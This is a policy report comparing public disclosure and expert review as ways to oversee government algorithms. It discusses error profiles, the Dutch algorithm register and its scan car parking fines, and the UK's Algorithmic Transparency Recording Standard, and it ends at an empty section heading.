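# Public Disclosure and Expert Review in the Oversight of AI Systems

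## Publishing and expert review: how each is supposed to work

Oversight of an AI system means having people outside the team that built or runs it check whether it works as its operator claims and what harm it does. Governments have two main ways to do this. They can require public disclosure, which makes information about the system available to everyone without a request, so that anyone can look for faults. Or they can arrange expert review, in which people with technical training examine the system, often using material the public never sees. Most governments do some of both, and most employ few people who could analyze an AI system themselves. Publication appeals to such governments because outsiders look for faults for free, but those outsiders may not understand what they read, which is why expert review also appeals.

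A hypothetical system illustrates the difference. A city pays housing benefit to tens of thousands of households but has enough staff to investigate only a few thousand claims a year. It buys a statistical model trained on the records of past investigations. The model uses the city's data on a claimant (age, rent, household size, changes of address, missed appointments) to produce a risk score, and every claim that scores above a cut-off goes to an investigator. People under investigation have to hand over bank statements, and some wait months for their money.

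A claimant who gets the letter learns very little from it. If the city keeps an algorithm register, a public list describing the algorithms it uses, she can find out that a model picked her claim, roughly which kinds of data went into the score, and perhaps where to complain. But she sees only the decision on her own claim, so she cannot tell whether the model treats people like her worse than others.

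A journalist can collect many decisions, but the people who write to newspapers are not a representative sample. A hundred letters of complaint would show that the model makes mistakes, but not how often. Published error figures would let the journalist find that out quickly. In this report, "intermediaries" means the journalists, researchers, campaign groups, lawyers and auditors who turn disclosed material into findings others can use.

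A regulator can order the city to hand over the contract, the test results and the list of inputs, but it may have no one on staff who can interpret the test results.

A specialist with full access could learn the most. Even with black-box access, which shows only a system's inputs and outputs, she could feed the model a thousand made-up claims that differ only in the number of missed appointments and see how the scores change. White-box access would also show her the model's internal workings, including how much each input counts. If she also had the training records, she might discover that past investigators had concentrated on two neighbourhoods and that the model had learned to do the same. She would probably need help to judge whether a missed appointment indicates anything under the benefit rules.

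An examination like hers is an audit if it is structured and measures the system, or the city's claims about it, against stated criteria. A third-party auditor is not part of the city or the regulator. A reader can't tell from the word "audited" alone whether the auditor read the paperwork or reran the model. The access an auditor needs depends on the question being asked.

### The chain behind publication

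Publication leads to a change in an AI system only if someone discloses the material, someone reads and understands it, someone acts on it, and the operator then changes course. If each of these four steps had an independent 70% chance of happening, the chance that the system would change would be only about one in four (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24).

An operator who expects readers may repair faults before anyone sees them. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, the law professors Cofone and Strandburg (2026) count this among the benefits of disclosure, because having to reveal information gives an organisation a reason to understand and validate its own system. But this works only while the operator believes that the rest of the process might work.

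The classic argument for publicity comes from Brandeis (1913), who wrote in *Other People's Money* about the commissions that American investment bankers took for selling stocks and bonds. His most famous line, "Sunlight is said to be the best of disinfectants", introduces a proposal to make bankers print their commission in every prospectus and advertisement. He thought investors put up with excessive commissions partly because bankers controlled access to safe investments and partly because investors did not know what the commissions were. With disclosure, investors who found a commission unreasonable would refuse to buy. Enough refusals would amount to a "strike" of capital, and commissions would fall towards a fair level without any official having to set them.

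As evidence, Brandeis cited London, where syndicates had recently offered nine securities issues worth about $136 million and the public had bought, on average, only about a tenth. The *Daily Mail* attributed this to resentment of underwriters' commissions. This is only one newspaper's explanation of one bad season, and the same article reported that buyers were holding out for a lower price, which is as much a shrewd tactic as a protest.

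The conditions Brandeis attached to disclosure are less well known than his line about sunlight. Disclosure had to be "real", meaning that the facts had to reach investors, in large type, whether or not they asked for them. He thought filing a statement with an official would be almost as useless as a food law that let manufacturers list their ingredients with a government department but not on the label. Britain had tried something similar, and he thought its act had largely failed, partly because the statement went only to a public official and partly because investors could waive their right to it.

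Two features of his case don't apply well to the housing model. A commission is a single number that a buyer can compare with a price, and a risk model has no such obvious number. More seriously, an investor can withhold her money, but a tenant on housing benefit has nothing to withhold because she cannot take her claim to another city. Someone else has to act on what is published, whether a court, a council, a newspaper or a regulator.

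### Fire alarms and police patrols

In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, the political scientists McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) responded to a common complaint that the US Congress neglected its oversight of federal agencies. They distinguished two kinds of oversight. In "police patrol" oversight, legislators routinely inspect agencies on their own initiative by reading documents, commissioning scientific studies, sending people into the field and holding hearings. In "fire alarm" oversight, legislators set up arrangements that let citizens and interest groups watch the agencies, and then wait for someone to complain.

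On this account, legislators prefer alarms because the groups do the watching, while legislators deal only with what their voters care about and take the credit. McCubbins and Schwartz concluded that the agencies were far more accountable than they looked. In a lecture on their article, Magazinnik (2020, *Introduction to the American Political Process*) says an alarm needs access to information, standing to challenge decisions in court, and help for people to act together. Public disclosure supplies only the information, so a city that publishes a register but offers no route of appeal has an incomplete alarm.

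Published material mostly feeds alarms, and expert review mostly resembles a patrol, but the match is not exact. An expert agency can also wait for complaints, and a patrol can start from published figures.

Both kinds of oversight have problems. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability*, describe three ways a legislator can get information about an agency. She can monitor it directly, but this takes time and defeats much of the purpose of delegating to specialists. She can ask the agency, which has the facts but may be reluctant to share them. Or she can listen to a knowledgeable outsider, who may have an interest in misleading her. Bawn (1994), in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*, adds that people who sound alarms are by definition affected by the agency's decisions, so their reports are not automatically credible. Outsiders become credible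 when they must give something up to speak, when they would be penalized for lying, or when the legislator knows that they share her goals.

Bawn also distinguishes organised interests, which already have the expertise to see what an agency's proposal would do and a reputation to lose if they lie, from unorganised ones, which have to spend effort on learning before they can say anything useful. Housing benefit claimants look much more like the unorganised kind. If so, alarms will ring least reliably for the people whom a fraud model affects most.

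Alarms can also distort the behaviour of the people they are meant to discipline. In *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, Cameron and Gordon studied voters who depend on challengers and interest groups for news about elected officials. How much this news helps them depends on whether they can verify it, what the messengers have reason to withhold, and how well officials can respond by claiming credit. Officials may also try to reduce the chance of bad news even when this leaves voters worse off. Because of this effect, *Accountability Reconsidered* (2023), the volume containing the chapter, ranks alarms a distant second to a fully informed electorate. The chapter is about elections, but a benefits office could react in the same way. To avoid a headline about one fraudster, a city might lower the model's cut-off and investigate hundreds more honest people, whose cases would not make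 the news.

### What people say against publishing

Operators who want to keep a system private usually say that people would game it, that it contains trade secrets, or that nobody would understand it. New York City's school admissions lottery uses an algorithm to match pupils to schools based on priority rules and random numbers. Cofone and Strandburg recount that officials have defended keeping the process from families by citing trade secrecy and the risk that parents would game the system.

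They define gaming as behaviour that makes someone look more eligible than she is. They argue that a disclosure can cause much of it only if four conditions hold together: the system relies on a loose stand-in (a "proxy") for what it is meant to measure; the published detail concerns something people can change; changing it is easy enough to be worth the trouble; and the change improves a person's result without making her more deserving of it. A claimant cannot alter her age, so publishing that the housing model uses age does not help a cheat. She can stop missing appointments, but if she is honest and the model had been treating missed appointments as a sign of guilt, her new punctuality corrects an error, which society should welcome.

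They also think that accurate systems are usually hard to game. Their example is a charity that wants employees devoted to community service. If it screens for a single ten-hour stint of volunteering, the test is a poor measure of devotion because anyone can pass it. If it asks for five years at ten hours a week, hardly anyone will fake it. The exceptions are cases where a sign is only accidentally linked to what it indicates and the people under scrutiny control that link. A gang's secret meeting place identifies its members very well until the gang hears that the police know the address. Some fraud detection is like this. A rule that catches several claims sharing one bank account works until fraudsters read about it, so a city would have good reason to keep it secret.

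The trade secret objection rests on the idea that developers will not invest if rivals can copy their models. This does not apply when the city built the model itself, since the public has already paid for it. The objection is also weak when the city commissioned a bespoke model, because the contract price can cover the cost of invention. It is stronger for an off-the-shelf product that a company sells to many cities, but even there Cofone and Strandburg doubt that unlimited secrecy makes sense. The law ordinarily lets competitors reverse-engineer a secret or discover it independently, which keeps the protection roughly in proportion to the investment. Competitors can do neither if they have no access to the model and only the operator holds the training data.

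The objection that people can't understand disclosures has the best survey evidence. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 400 people on how well current transparency about generative AI reflects their needs. "Very well" was the answer from 53% of people who build such systems and 49% of policymakers, but only 28% of ordinary users. The survey covers chatbots and similar tools, not government models, and the researchers found many of the 56 policymakers through their own contacts. The gap still fits the suspicion that technical people write disclosures that mainly technical people can use.

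That argument supports writing better disclosures or using an intermediary more than it supports secrecy. Even if a complicated model can't be explained line by line, its purpose, training data and error rates can be. Cofone and Strandburg add that the operator chose the complicated model, often for a small gain in performance over one that people could understand.

### What people say against relying on experts

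Experts are scarce, and governments find them especially hard to hire. A count of data scientists understates the shortage, because judging the housing model takes knowledge of both machine learning and benefit rules, and few people have both. A team can combine them, but it costs more. Publication has the same problem, because the tenants' union that wants to use the city's figures also needs both kinds of knowledge and has less money.

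Another risk is capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the interests of those it oversees. This can happen even without bribery. A reviewer who depends on the city's engineers to explain the database, and on the city's goodwill for access next year, has reasons to soften criticism. An auditor paid by the city also has a financial reason to do so. The risk of capture is one reason for scepticism about proposals for a single agency to approve algorithms, as the US Food and Drug Administration approves medicines.

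The third complaint is that expert review gives reviewers access to secret information but still keeps it from the public. Reviewers often sign confidentiality agreements, and the operator may insist on redaction, the removal of material from a report before publication. A reader of a favourable report then cannot tell whether the model is sound or the reviewer was lenient. Economists use the term "credence good" for a product whose quality buyers cannot judge even after using it. Cofone and Strandburg apply the term to AI systems that make decisions, and it applies equally to audits of those systems.

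### Why an operator's secrecy deserves suspicion

Cofone and Strandburg try to get past the conflict between these objections by asking whose interests secrecy serves. They draw on the principal-agent problem from economics, in which a principal gives an agent a task but cannot see everything the agent does, and so cannot be sure the agent is doing what the principal would want.

The paper treats the public as the principal and whoever designs or runs a consequential decision system as the public's agent. This is uncontroversial when the agent is a city. The paper extends the idea to private companies that make decisions about jobs, housing, education and credit, on the ground that discrimination and consumer law already oblige them to carry out public purposes. It acknowledges that how far such duties should reach is contested and does not try to settle the question.

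Agents can drift from their principals' interests, and an operator can do so at two points. When designing the system, it may put in too little effort, or work to prevent mistakes that would embarrass it while neglecting those that harm people who have no say. Cofone and Strandburg cite PredPol, a program that predicted where crimes would occur. Depending on the type of crime, between 99.4% and 99.9% of its predictions were false alarms. They attribute this to the buyers' incentives: a police department will complain about a crime the software missed, but the people it wrongly pointed to have no say in the purchase. This explanation is plausible, but crime at a particular place and time is also hard to predict, and the error rate alone is not enough to tell the two causes apart.

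The same drift affects decisions about disclosure. Disclosure can expose the operator to liability, damage its reputation and limit its freedom of action, while most of the benefit goes to other people. So an operator will tend to overstate the danger of gaming and the value of its trade secrets, perhaps sincerely. These objections may still be true in a given case, but the argument is that nobody should accept them on the operator's word and that someone else should weigh them.

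Outsiders need some evidence they can see before anyone settles the dispute about secrecy. Cofone and Strandburg propose the error profile, which shows how often a system errs in each direction and how those errors fall on different groups. They argue that an operator can publish it safely, because cheats cannot learn from it which details to falsify and rivals cannot learn how to build the model. They would draw different inferences from different patterns of error, but an operator with a bad profile would have to justify it and, if it could not, disclose more in stages.

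| Error profile | What Cofone and Strandburg infer | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Few errors of either kind, in every group | Little sign of self-serving design | Usually full disclosure, unless the operator can show a real risk of gaming or copying |
| Many errors of both kinds | Probable neglect, unless a rough first sorting is all the task needs | Broad disclosure; gaming and trade secrets carry almost no weight |
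| A moderate number, mostly of one kind | Either a defensible value judgement or the operator's own convenience | The operator explains the imbalance and discloses enough for others to test the explanation |
| A moderate number, unevenly spread across groups | A strong sign of neglect or bias | Justification, then further disclosure in stages, some of it perhaps only to an oversight body |

An imbalance between the two kinds of error can be justified. Criminal courts are supposed to let ten guilty people go rather than punish one innocent person. Wrongly refusing food stamps to a hungry family almost certainly does more harm than wrongly granting them to a comfortable one. An imbalance can also expose an inconsistency. If the housing model misses most of the fraud and the city has tolerated that for years, its sudden worry that disclosure would help fraudsters deserves skepticism.

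### An error profile, worked through

Suppose the city tests its model on 1,000 honest claimants who are long-term residents and 1,000 who arrived recently. The model wrongly flags 50 of the long-term residents and 120 of the recent arrivals.

Those rates are 5% for honest long-term residents and 12% for honest newcomers. An honest newcomer is therefore 2.4 times as likely to face an investigation, which means 70 more investigations per thousand people. If the city had published only the combined figure of 8.5% (170 out of 2,000), the rate would have sounded tolerable and the difference would have been hidden. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance. With samples of this size, the difference of seven percentage points has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so it is more than five times what chance would typically produce. If each group had only 100 people, with 5 and 12 wrongly flagged,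 the same gap could plausibly be chance, so a profile should include the counts behind its percentages.

Most statisticians would call an honest person whom the model flags a false positive, because the model's result for suspicion was positive. Cofone and Strandburg call her a false negative, because they label outcomes from the point of view of the person concerned, and being flagged is bad for her. A reader who confuses the two conventions will reverse the meaning of the labels in the published table.

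Nobody needed the source code or the list of inputs for any of this. The figures are enough for a councillor or a journalist to ask the city for an explanation, and under Cofone and Strandburg's rule they oblige the city to give one.

They do not explain the cause. The city may hold thinner records on newcomers, so the model's predictions about them are less reliable. Past investigators may have targeted the districts where newcomers live. The model may treat a recent change of address as suspicious, and all newcomers have one. Or someone may have intended the result. Each cause calls for a different remedy (better records, different training data, dropping an input, dismissing a manager), so choosing one requires examining the system itself.

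The figures also leave out the fraud that the model failed to catch. Suppose each group also includes 200 dishonest claimants, and the model misses 100 of them among the long-term residents and 30 among the newcomers. Adding these to the earlier 50 and 120 errors gives 150 errors among 1,200 claimants in each group, or 12.5%. The city could truthfully announce that its model is equally accurate for both groups, even though the mistakes favour dishonest long-term residents and burden honest newcomers. Cofone and Strandburg call this "disparate asymmetry" and find it in COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether American defendants will reoffend. Its overall error rates were similar for black and white defendants, but its mistakes more often harmed black defendants and more often benefited white ones.

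It is harder to know who was honest. The city learns almost nothing about the claims it doesn't investigate, so a proper profile would require it to investigate a random sample of the claims that the model did not flag. Cofone and Strandburg accept approximations, such as an intensive review of some cases or the data on which the developer tested the model. But if investigators are quicker to record a newcomer's honest mistake as fraud, some of those 120 people will be counted as correct flags, and the profile will make the model look better than it is.

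The city also does the calculations, so the agent whose motives are in doubt produces the evidence about them. Cofone and Strandburg would require operators to use best-practice methods and to publish the method with the result. They would count the lack of any profile against the operator. Where nobody can establish who was honest, they would fall back on the distribution of outcomes, meaning how many people in each group the model flags. These rules make it harder for the city to produce flattering numbers, but an auditor still has to check that it followed the method it described.

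The claim that a profile is entirely safe to publish also seems slightly too strong. A would-be fraudster who reads that the model misses half the fraud among people like him learns his odds of escaping detection, though not how to improve them. This harm is small compared with the 70 extra investigations.

### Who should see the rest

Someone has to see more than the profile to find out why the newcomers fare worse. Cofone and Strandburg regard public disclosure as the "gold standard" because the public is the principal. But the public includes cheats and competitors, and most people could do little with partly redacted code. Cofone and Strandburg therefore suggest other audiences for the most detailed material. If the only obstacle is that the public cannot interpret the material, they suggest disclosing it to these audiences as well as to the public.

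An independent auditor can examine the system and publish a report that leaves out its secrets. An expert government agency can also act as the reviewer, and so can a court. In a lawsuit, a judge can issue a protective order that restricts material to the other side's lawyers and experts, or can examine it privately. Outside court, a union or public interest organisation might play a similar role.

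Each of these intermediaries has interests of its own. An auditor may want to be hired again, for example, and an agency may want to avoid conflict. Cofone and Strandburg concede that no perfect solution exists and offer some rules of thumb. Expert agencies make most sense as a check on private operators, presumably because when a government agency reviews a city's model, the state is reviewing itself. Independent auditors can examine either kind of operator, provided someone pays attention to how their work is funded. Representatives of a group should perhaps owe its members a legal duty of loyalty.

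Their argument is about who should receive what information. They assume, for the purposes of that argument, that disclosure to the public or to an oversight body leads to desirable accountability, and they describe securing that result as a complex governance problem in its own right. A city could publish the 5% and 12% figures, for example, and still have nobody read them.

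## The Dutch algorithm register

Amsterdam and Helsinki opened the first public algorithm registers on 28 September 2020, with eight systems between them. As The Next Web (2020) reported that day, Helsinki listed four chatbots and a system that manages the city library's collection. Amsterdam listed automated parking control, a tool that analyses reports of problems in public space, and a model that estimates how likely a holiday rental is to be illegal. Each city described the data its systems used, how they worked and who governed them. Amsterdam intended to add all its other algorithms eventually.

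The Dutch parliament then asked for a national register, while the country was dealing with the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. The national Algorithm Register opened in December 2022 with 109 algorithms from 14 organisations, according to ICTU's *Doelgroepenanalyse Algoritmeregister* (2023), a user study for the interior ministry. It had 675 entries at the start of 2025, when Amsterdam merged its own register into it. By April 2026, more than 500 public bodies had published over 1,300 algorithms, according to Digital Government's *How Amsterdam helped shape Algorithm Register's success* (2026). The latest count, from the register's own listing that spring, is 1,424 entries. The ministry wants 1,600 in 2026.

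These totals are a poor measure of oversight, because an entry can describe almost any software and every entry counts equally towards the 1,600. The ten most recently edited entries in that listing included a payroll platform, a tool that blacks out personal details in documents, and a system that supports decisions on Schengen visas.

Dutch public bodies have no general legal duty to use the register. Parliament asked the government in January 2025 to consider one, and the interior ministry (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2025) replied in September that it did not think the time was right. State Secretary Van Marum, who signed the letter, preferred to develop common standards that an independent IT auditor could use to check an organisation's use of algorithms. The organisation's leaders would answer for the result to their elected council, and then to a central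 supervisor. He also wrote that complete and correct registration depends on solid oversight. On that view, the register cannot replace expert review, because it needs such review to work.

### One entry, field by field

Parking control was on Amsterdam's first list, and dozens of Dutch municipalities now do it in much the same way. A scan car drives past parked vehicles, photographs their number plates and checks each plate against a national database of parking rights. The southern city of Breda has used one since January 2020. Its entry in the Algorithm Register, *Scanauto*, is fuller than many.

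| Field | What Breda discloses | What a reader cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Enforcing paid parking and catching cars on the pavement, with less labour and more checks than before | Whether the extra checks have made streets safer or more pleasant |
| Data | Location, number plate, car model, raw images, parking rights, a map of the bays | How long the city keeps photographs of suspected cars |
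| Human role | An officer assesses every car that seems to have no parking right, and can reject the case | How long the officer looks, and how often officers reject a case |
| Risk management | A fault can make the system misidentify a plate, so a person checks | How often this happens, and what else goes wrong |
| Impact assessment | A data protection impact assessment, or DPIA, which sets out the privacy risks of a system | What the assessment concluded |
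| Publication category | "Impactful", the label for algorithms in processes that affect people, such as fining them | Whether anyone outside the city checked the label |
| Supplier | ARS Traffic & Transport Technology | What the city's contract demands of the supplier |

This is of some use to a driver who has been fined. She learns that an officer should have looked at the photograph, and she can follow links to the legal basis. She can also learn from a passage about blurring faces that people can ask to see the image. The information is much less useful to a journalist, who can't calculate an error profile from it because Breda gives no figures for fines, objections or errors.

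The register's operators translate entries into English by machine, which has introduced a separate error. According to the English text, Breda deletes the record if it finds "enforcement actions" and pursues the driver if it finds none. The software presumably mistranslated the Dutch term for a parking right.

Many organisations disclose less than Breda. Seven of the ten entries at the top of the spring listing had nothing in the impact assessment field, and one of those seven was in the "impactful" category. Ten recently edited entries are not a representative sample, but the field is also blank in two of the five scan car entries that the register's website lists as similar to Breda's. A blank field doesn't show whether the organisation skipped the assessment, judged it unnecessary, or did it and forgot to mention it.

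### What the register leaves out

Readers can see when a field in the register is empty but not when an entire entry is missing, so someone has to count the systems independently before anyone can judge how complete the register is. The Netherlands Court of Audit, the state auditor, examined nine government algorithms closely in 2022 and did such a count in 2024. It asked 70 central government organisations about their AI and learned of 433 systems that they were using or had used. The police had the most, with 23, followed by the employee insurance agency with 10, while 88% of the organisations used no more than three.

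Only 5% of the 433 systems, or about 22, were in the register. The organisations said they had not weighed the opportunities against the risks for more than half of their systems. For 35% of the systems in use, they did not know whether the system was performing as they had hoped, in some cases because they had never set a goal.

Registration was voluntary, so the 5% figure does not mean that organisations were breaking the rules. Of the 433 systems, 167 were experiments and organisations had already shut down 141. If those two groups do not overlap, 125 systems remained, and the register covered at most about 17% of them. About two-thirds of the 433 mainly served internal processes, such as turning speech into text, and had no direct effect on citizens or businesses. A reasonable register might leave many of these out. The missing assessments are harder to excuse, because an organisation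 that has not considered a system's risks has little basis for deciding that the public need not know about it.

The Court of Audit also concluded that organisations have an incentive to classify their own systems as low risk, and they classified most of them as "minimal risk". The European Union's AI Act imposes extra conditions on high-risk systems and bans those with unacceptable risk, so a lower classification means less work. It can also mean less public disclosure, because the ministries' later promises to register their systems depend on the same kind of classification.

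Since the inquiry, under pressure from parliament, ministries have promised that by the end of 2025 they will register the high-risk AI systems they use, and some have set out plans for other "impactful" algorithms. Papers from the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, describe a project group at the justice and asylum ministries that helps their organisations write entries in plain language. The Ministry of General Affairs finished an inventory in 2024, found one impactful algorithm and registered it, according to another Tweede Kamer paper. The ministries now report their progress every year.

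The Court of Audit's 5% figure covers AI in central government, while the register also includes municipalities and ordinary software. The register's growth therefore does not mean that the percentage has risen in proportion, and updating it would take another count.

### Who reads it

In May and June 2023, ICTU interviewed 50 people in 43 conversations and watched them click through the register's site. Eight conversations were with supervisors, eight with specialists, four with ordinary citizens and two with journalists. Of the 50 people, 27 called the register a good initiative and were pleased with what was online, but 28 thought it was not yet very useful and 31 found its goals and audiences unclear.

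Many interviewees could not find the full list of algorithms without the researcher's help. A search for *parkeren*, the Dutch verb for parking, returned nothing, while *parkeer* worked. Jargon and abbreviations put off 28 people, and empty fields, such as the legal basis or a contact address, worried 18. Another 19 distrusted the quality of what organisations wrote about themselves, including their estimates of risk. Seven asked why anyone would publish a sensitive algorithm when doing so would probably bring questions and hassle.

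Eight people wanted every decision letter to point to the algorithm behind it. That would come close to Brandeis's "real" disclosure.

The register was six months old at the time and developers have since changed the site, so some of these complaints may be out of date. ICTU gives no visitor figures, and interviews by appointment cannot show how many people open the register on their own. Some intermediaries do use it. For example, *Naleving van de AVG omtrent algoritmen bij de tien grootste gemeenten* (Bagchi, 2025), written for the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, draws on the register and other public documents to examine how the ten largest municipalities comply with data protection law.

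A more systematic check may be coming. In 2025 the interior ministry asked the government's own audit service to test the quality and completeness of the entries. By April 2026 the ministry was describing a milder inquiry into how organisations experience publishing and how consistently they fill in the fields. It said the findings were still to come.

### The scan car fines

On 9 April 2026 the Dutch newspaper *AD* ran a headline about half a million wrongful parking fines a year from scan cars. DutchNews covered the story in English in *Technology gets parking fines wrong in one in 10 cases* (2026). Both articles were based on *Inzet van scanauto's voor parkeerhandhaving* (2026), a study by the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, which also coordinates the supervision of algorithms. The authority had written to ten municipalities in late 2024, and the nine that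 used scan cars answered its questions. It also spoke to suppliers, ombudsmen and an interest group.

It estimates that 250 to 375 million scans a year nationwide lead to 3 to 5 million fines, more than 10% of them wrongful. Most municipalities charge the legal maximum of almost €80 on top of the unpaid parking fee.

An accurate machine can still produce many wrongful fines. In the surveyed municipalities, 1,000 scans led to about 11 fines, which led to 2 objections, of which the municipality upheld 1. The authority assumes that one more driver was wrongly fined and did not object. Two errors in 1,000 scans is an error rate of 0.2%, which at 370 million scans a year means about 740,000 wrongful fines. Drivers experience the fines rather than the scans, and two wrongful fines out of 11 is 18%. (The authority arrives at 15%, apparently because it uses a national estimate of one fine for every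 75 scans.) The authority therefore wants municipalities to track the "false discovery rate", the share of fines that are wrong. To estimate it, they would have to investigate a sample of the fines that nobody contested.

The second error in each thousand is an assumption, but the claim of hundreds of thousands holds without it, since the authority puts upheld objections alone at 300,000 to 450,000 a year. The national totals are less certain and could be too high, because they are extrapolated by population from a sample that includes two of the four largest cities, where officials issue far more fines per resident than in smaller places. The authority is also inconsistent about whether scan cars made things worse. It concludes that they have sharply increased the share of wrongful fines, but earlier in the same study it says that its data are too incomplete to compare them with the old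 process.

Misread plates are a small part of the problem, because the software reads plates very well. The camera may, however, miss a driver who is unloading, or a disabled parking card behind the windscreen. In at least four of the nine municipalities, the officer who decides sees only the photographs and some data on screen. The authority cites a report by the Amsterdam broadcaster AT5 that officers get through dozens of images a minute. Breda's entry lists a misidentified plate as the only risk and a human check as the remedy, which would lead a reader to worry about misread plates rather than what the camera misses.

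Errors also pile up, because the car returns before the first letter arrives. One resident reported a new number plate to the municipality, but it failed to save the change properly. The resident soon had nine wrongful fines and a wheel clamp.

Amsterdam's system was very probably one of those in the study. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens does not name the municipalities, but its "Municipality A" is one of the four largest cities and has used scan cars since 2012, and Amsterdam is the only one of the four that began that year, according to the study's list of starting dates. There is also direct evidence that the city issues wrongful fines. According to Linda, a Dutch magazine, the broadcaster NOS asked the four cities for their objection files and found that Amsterdam had upheld 66% of objections, compared with 75% in Utrecht and Rotterdam and 37% in The Hague. People who object are more likely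 than others to have a good case, so 66% is not the error rate for all fines.

The system that Amsterdam had disclosed in 2020 was therefore part of the failure, and the register did little to expose it. The authority says it took up the subject because of years of news reports, the large share of successful objections and the many fines some people received. In McCubbins and Schwartz's terms, the objection procedure was the fire alarm. Some municipalities repeated the same mistake for several years while people kept objecting. NOS had to request the figures that revealed the pattern. None of the nine municipalities mentioned the scan car in the fine itself, so drivers had no particular reason to consult an algorithm register.

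The authority used the register to identify municipalities with scan cars and found it badly incomplete. It listed 15 municipalities, while news reports and other public information pointed to at least 40. Five of the nine surveyed municipalities still had no entry in December 2025, a year after the authority had written to them about these systems. Municipalities that do register their scan cars label them differently. Apeldoorn's entry, *Scan car*, is under "Other algorithms", although the authority considers scan cars "impactful" by the register's definition.

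The interior ministry's head of AI and algorithm policy, Suzie Kewal, had responded to this kind of criticism in a Digital Government article published two days before the study made headlines. "Registration is just the starting point," she said. In her view, the real work is discussing safeguards, risks and responsibilities, including whether an organisation did its impact assessment in time and whether it should stop using some systems. That is a fair description of what a register can do, but someone still has to do the work that follows registration. Of the nine municipalities, three did not supply the authority with a DPIA, and only one reported both an internal and an external audit of its scan cars.

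The national government did not take up the discussion either. When a member of parliament asked about the fines, the interior minister, Heerma (2026), replied in June that parking enforcement was a matter for municipalities and that he did not know which of them used scan cars. His ministry's register listed at least 15 that did, and the authority had published a longer list in its study two months earlier. He did not mention the register in his answers.

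A deadline seems to have had more effect. In April the authority called on every municipality with scan cars to register them quickly and announced that it would check on 1 July 2026. It had found no entry for Breda when it compiled its list. Breda's entry was edited at 9:21 a.m. on 30 June, and four of the five similar entries are dated the same month. Some of these may be routine updates, but the timing suggests that municipalities were responding to an inspector. But the check was on registration, and Breda's entry still contains no figure for wrongful fines.

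## Mandatory transparency records in the United Kingdom

The Dutch government has so far declined to create a general legal duty to register algorithms. The British government made registration compulsory for its own departments in February 2024, though by policy rather than by law. It uses the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), a template in which public bodies describe an algorithmic tool and how they use it. The completed records go into a repository on the government's website.

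The ATRS began in November 2021 as a voluntary scheme. Research on public attitudes suggested from the start that few people would read the records themselves. Participants in BritainThinks' *Complete transparency, complete simplicity* wanted as much information as possible to be available, most likely on a central website, but expected journalists and researchers to examine it for them and raise any concerns. The template's first tier describes the tool in a few sentences for the general public, and its second covers the data, technical design, risks and procurement for specialists.

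Few public bodies published records voluntarily. In March 2024, campaigners, academics and unions told the technology secretary in a letter that they had counted seven records in more than two years (Public Law Project, *The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard and the need for a statutory duty*, 2024). None came from the Home Office, which runs immigration, or from the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays most benefits. The signatories welcomed the new requirement, which the government had announced a month earlier, but wanted Parliament to write it into law.

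### Which tools need a record

The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) set out the detailed rules ten months after the announcement. They apply to all government departments and to agencies that provide frontline services or routinely deal with the public. Local councils may publish records but do not have to, so the hypothetical city would not be required to publish one for its housing benefit model.

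A tool needs a record if it interacts directly with the public or has a significant influence on decisions that affect people. Scoring or sorting cases counts as influence even when an official makes the final decision. The duty starts when a tool reaches the pilot stage. When a department retires a tool, it should update the record to show that it is no longer in use.

Whether software needs a record depends on how it is used. A program that turns handwriting into text needs no record when archivists run it on old papers, but it needs one when a department uses it to read application forms, because it might misread some people's handwriting and spoil their chances. This test is narrower and more sensible than the one for the Dutch register, under which a payroll platform qualifies for an entry.

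The ATRS also normally exempts models that inform broad policy, such as a forecast of demand for a service, and the ad hoc use of AI assistants by individual civil servants. In November 2026 Thomas (2026), in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*, reported from a freedom of information request that the Ministry of Defence does not centrally track staff use of AI assistants and leaves individual staff to verify what the AI produces. This need not breach the ATRS, which requires no record when an official drafts a paper with an assistant. But it does require one when a department uses a language model to summarise the public's responses to a consultation. The same assistant can do both jobs, so a ministry that does not track its use would have trouble noticing when a record became necessary.

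### What a department may withhold

Departments decide what to withhold by considering how they would respond if someone requested a complete record under the Freedom of Information Act. If they would release everything, they publish everything. If they would redact some details, they remove them or describe them more vaguely, for example by naming a broad type of data instead of the datasets. If they would refuse even to confirm that the tool exists, they publish no record.

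The scope policy treats that last case as rare and warns departments not to apply the exemption for commercial secrets too broadly. Under the policy, companies that want to sell tools for public decisions should expect some openness, and departments should tell them so when inviting bids. Departments may also withhold details that could help people game a tool.

The weakness is that the department itself decides how it would answer a hypothetical request, and nobody can challenge that decision by complaining to the Information Commissioner, an independent regulator, as they could if a real request were refused. Cofone and Strandburg's objection to taking an operator's word on gaming and trade secrets applies fairly strongly here, particularly since one of the policy's model explanations for departments is just "National security".

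### Who writes a record and who checks it

Each department names a single point of contact, who identifies the tools in scope and coordinates the records. For each tool, a lead collects information from the people who use it, the data scientists and any supplier. The lead then clears the text with the people who need to approve it, who can include the legal, ethics and communications teams and senior managers. Once the text is cleared, the lead emails it to the ATRS team at the central Government Digital Service, which gives advice and feedback before uploading it.

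Under the process described in the official guidance, *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), the central team can notice vague answers or empty fields. This is not an audit, because the process has no step in which anyone outside the department runs the tool or compares the record with the system it describes. The guidance tells departments to expect media attention and to have their communications staff ready.

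Writing a record takes most teams about three to five hours once they have the information, according to the guidance. At that rate, one person could write 125 records in 10 to 17 working weeks. Finding the tools, getting facts from suppliers and obtaining clearance take longer.

In Open Government Partnership's *Promoting Government Transparency of Algorithmic Tools in the United Kingdom*, Elena Hess-Rheingans of the Government Digital Service explains that ministers and senior civil servants had backed the requirement, but teams did not send in records just because it had been agreed in a meeting. Her office had to approach departments in phases and work with their chief data officers to map the tools they had.

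### What happens to a department that does not publish

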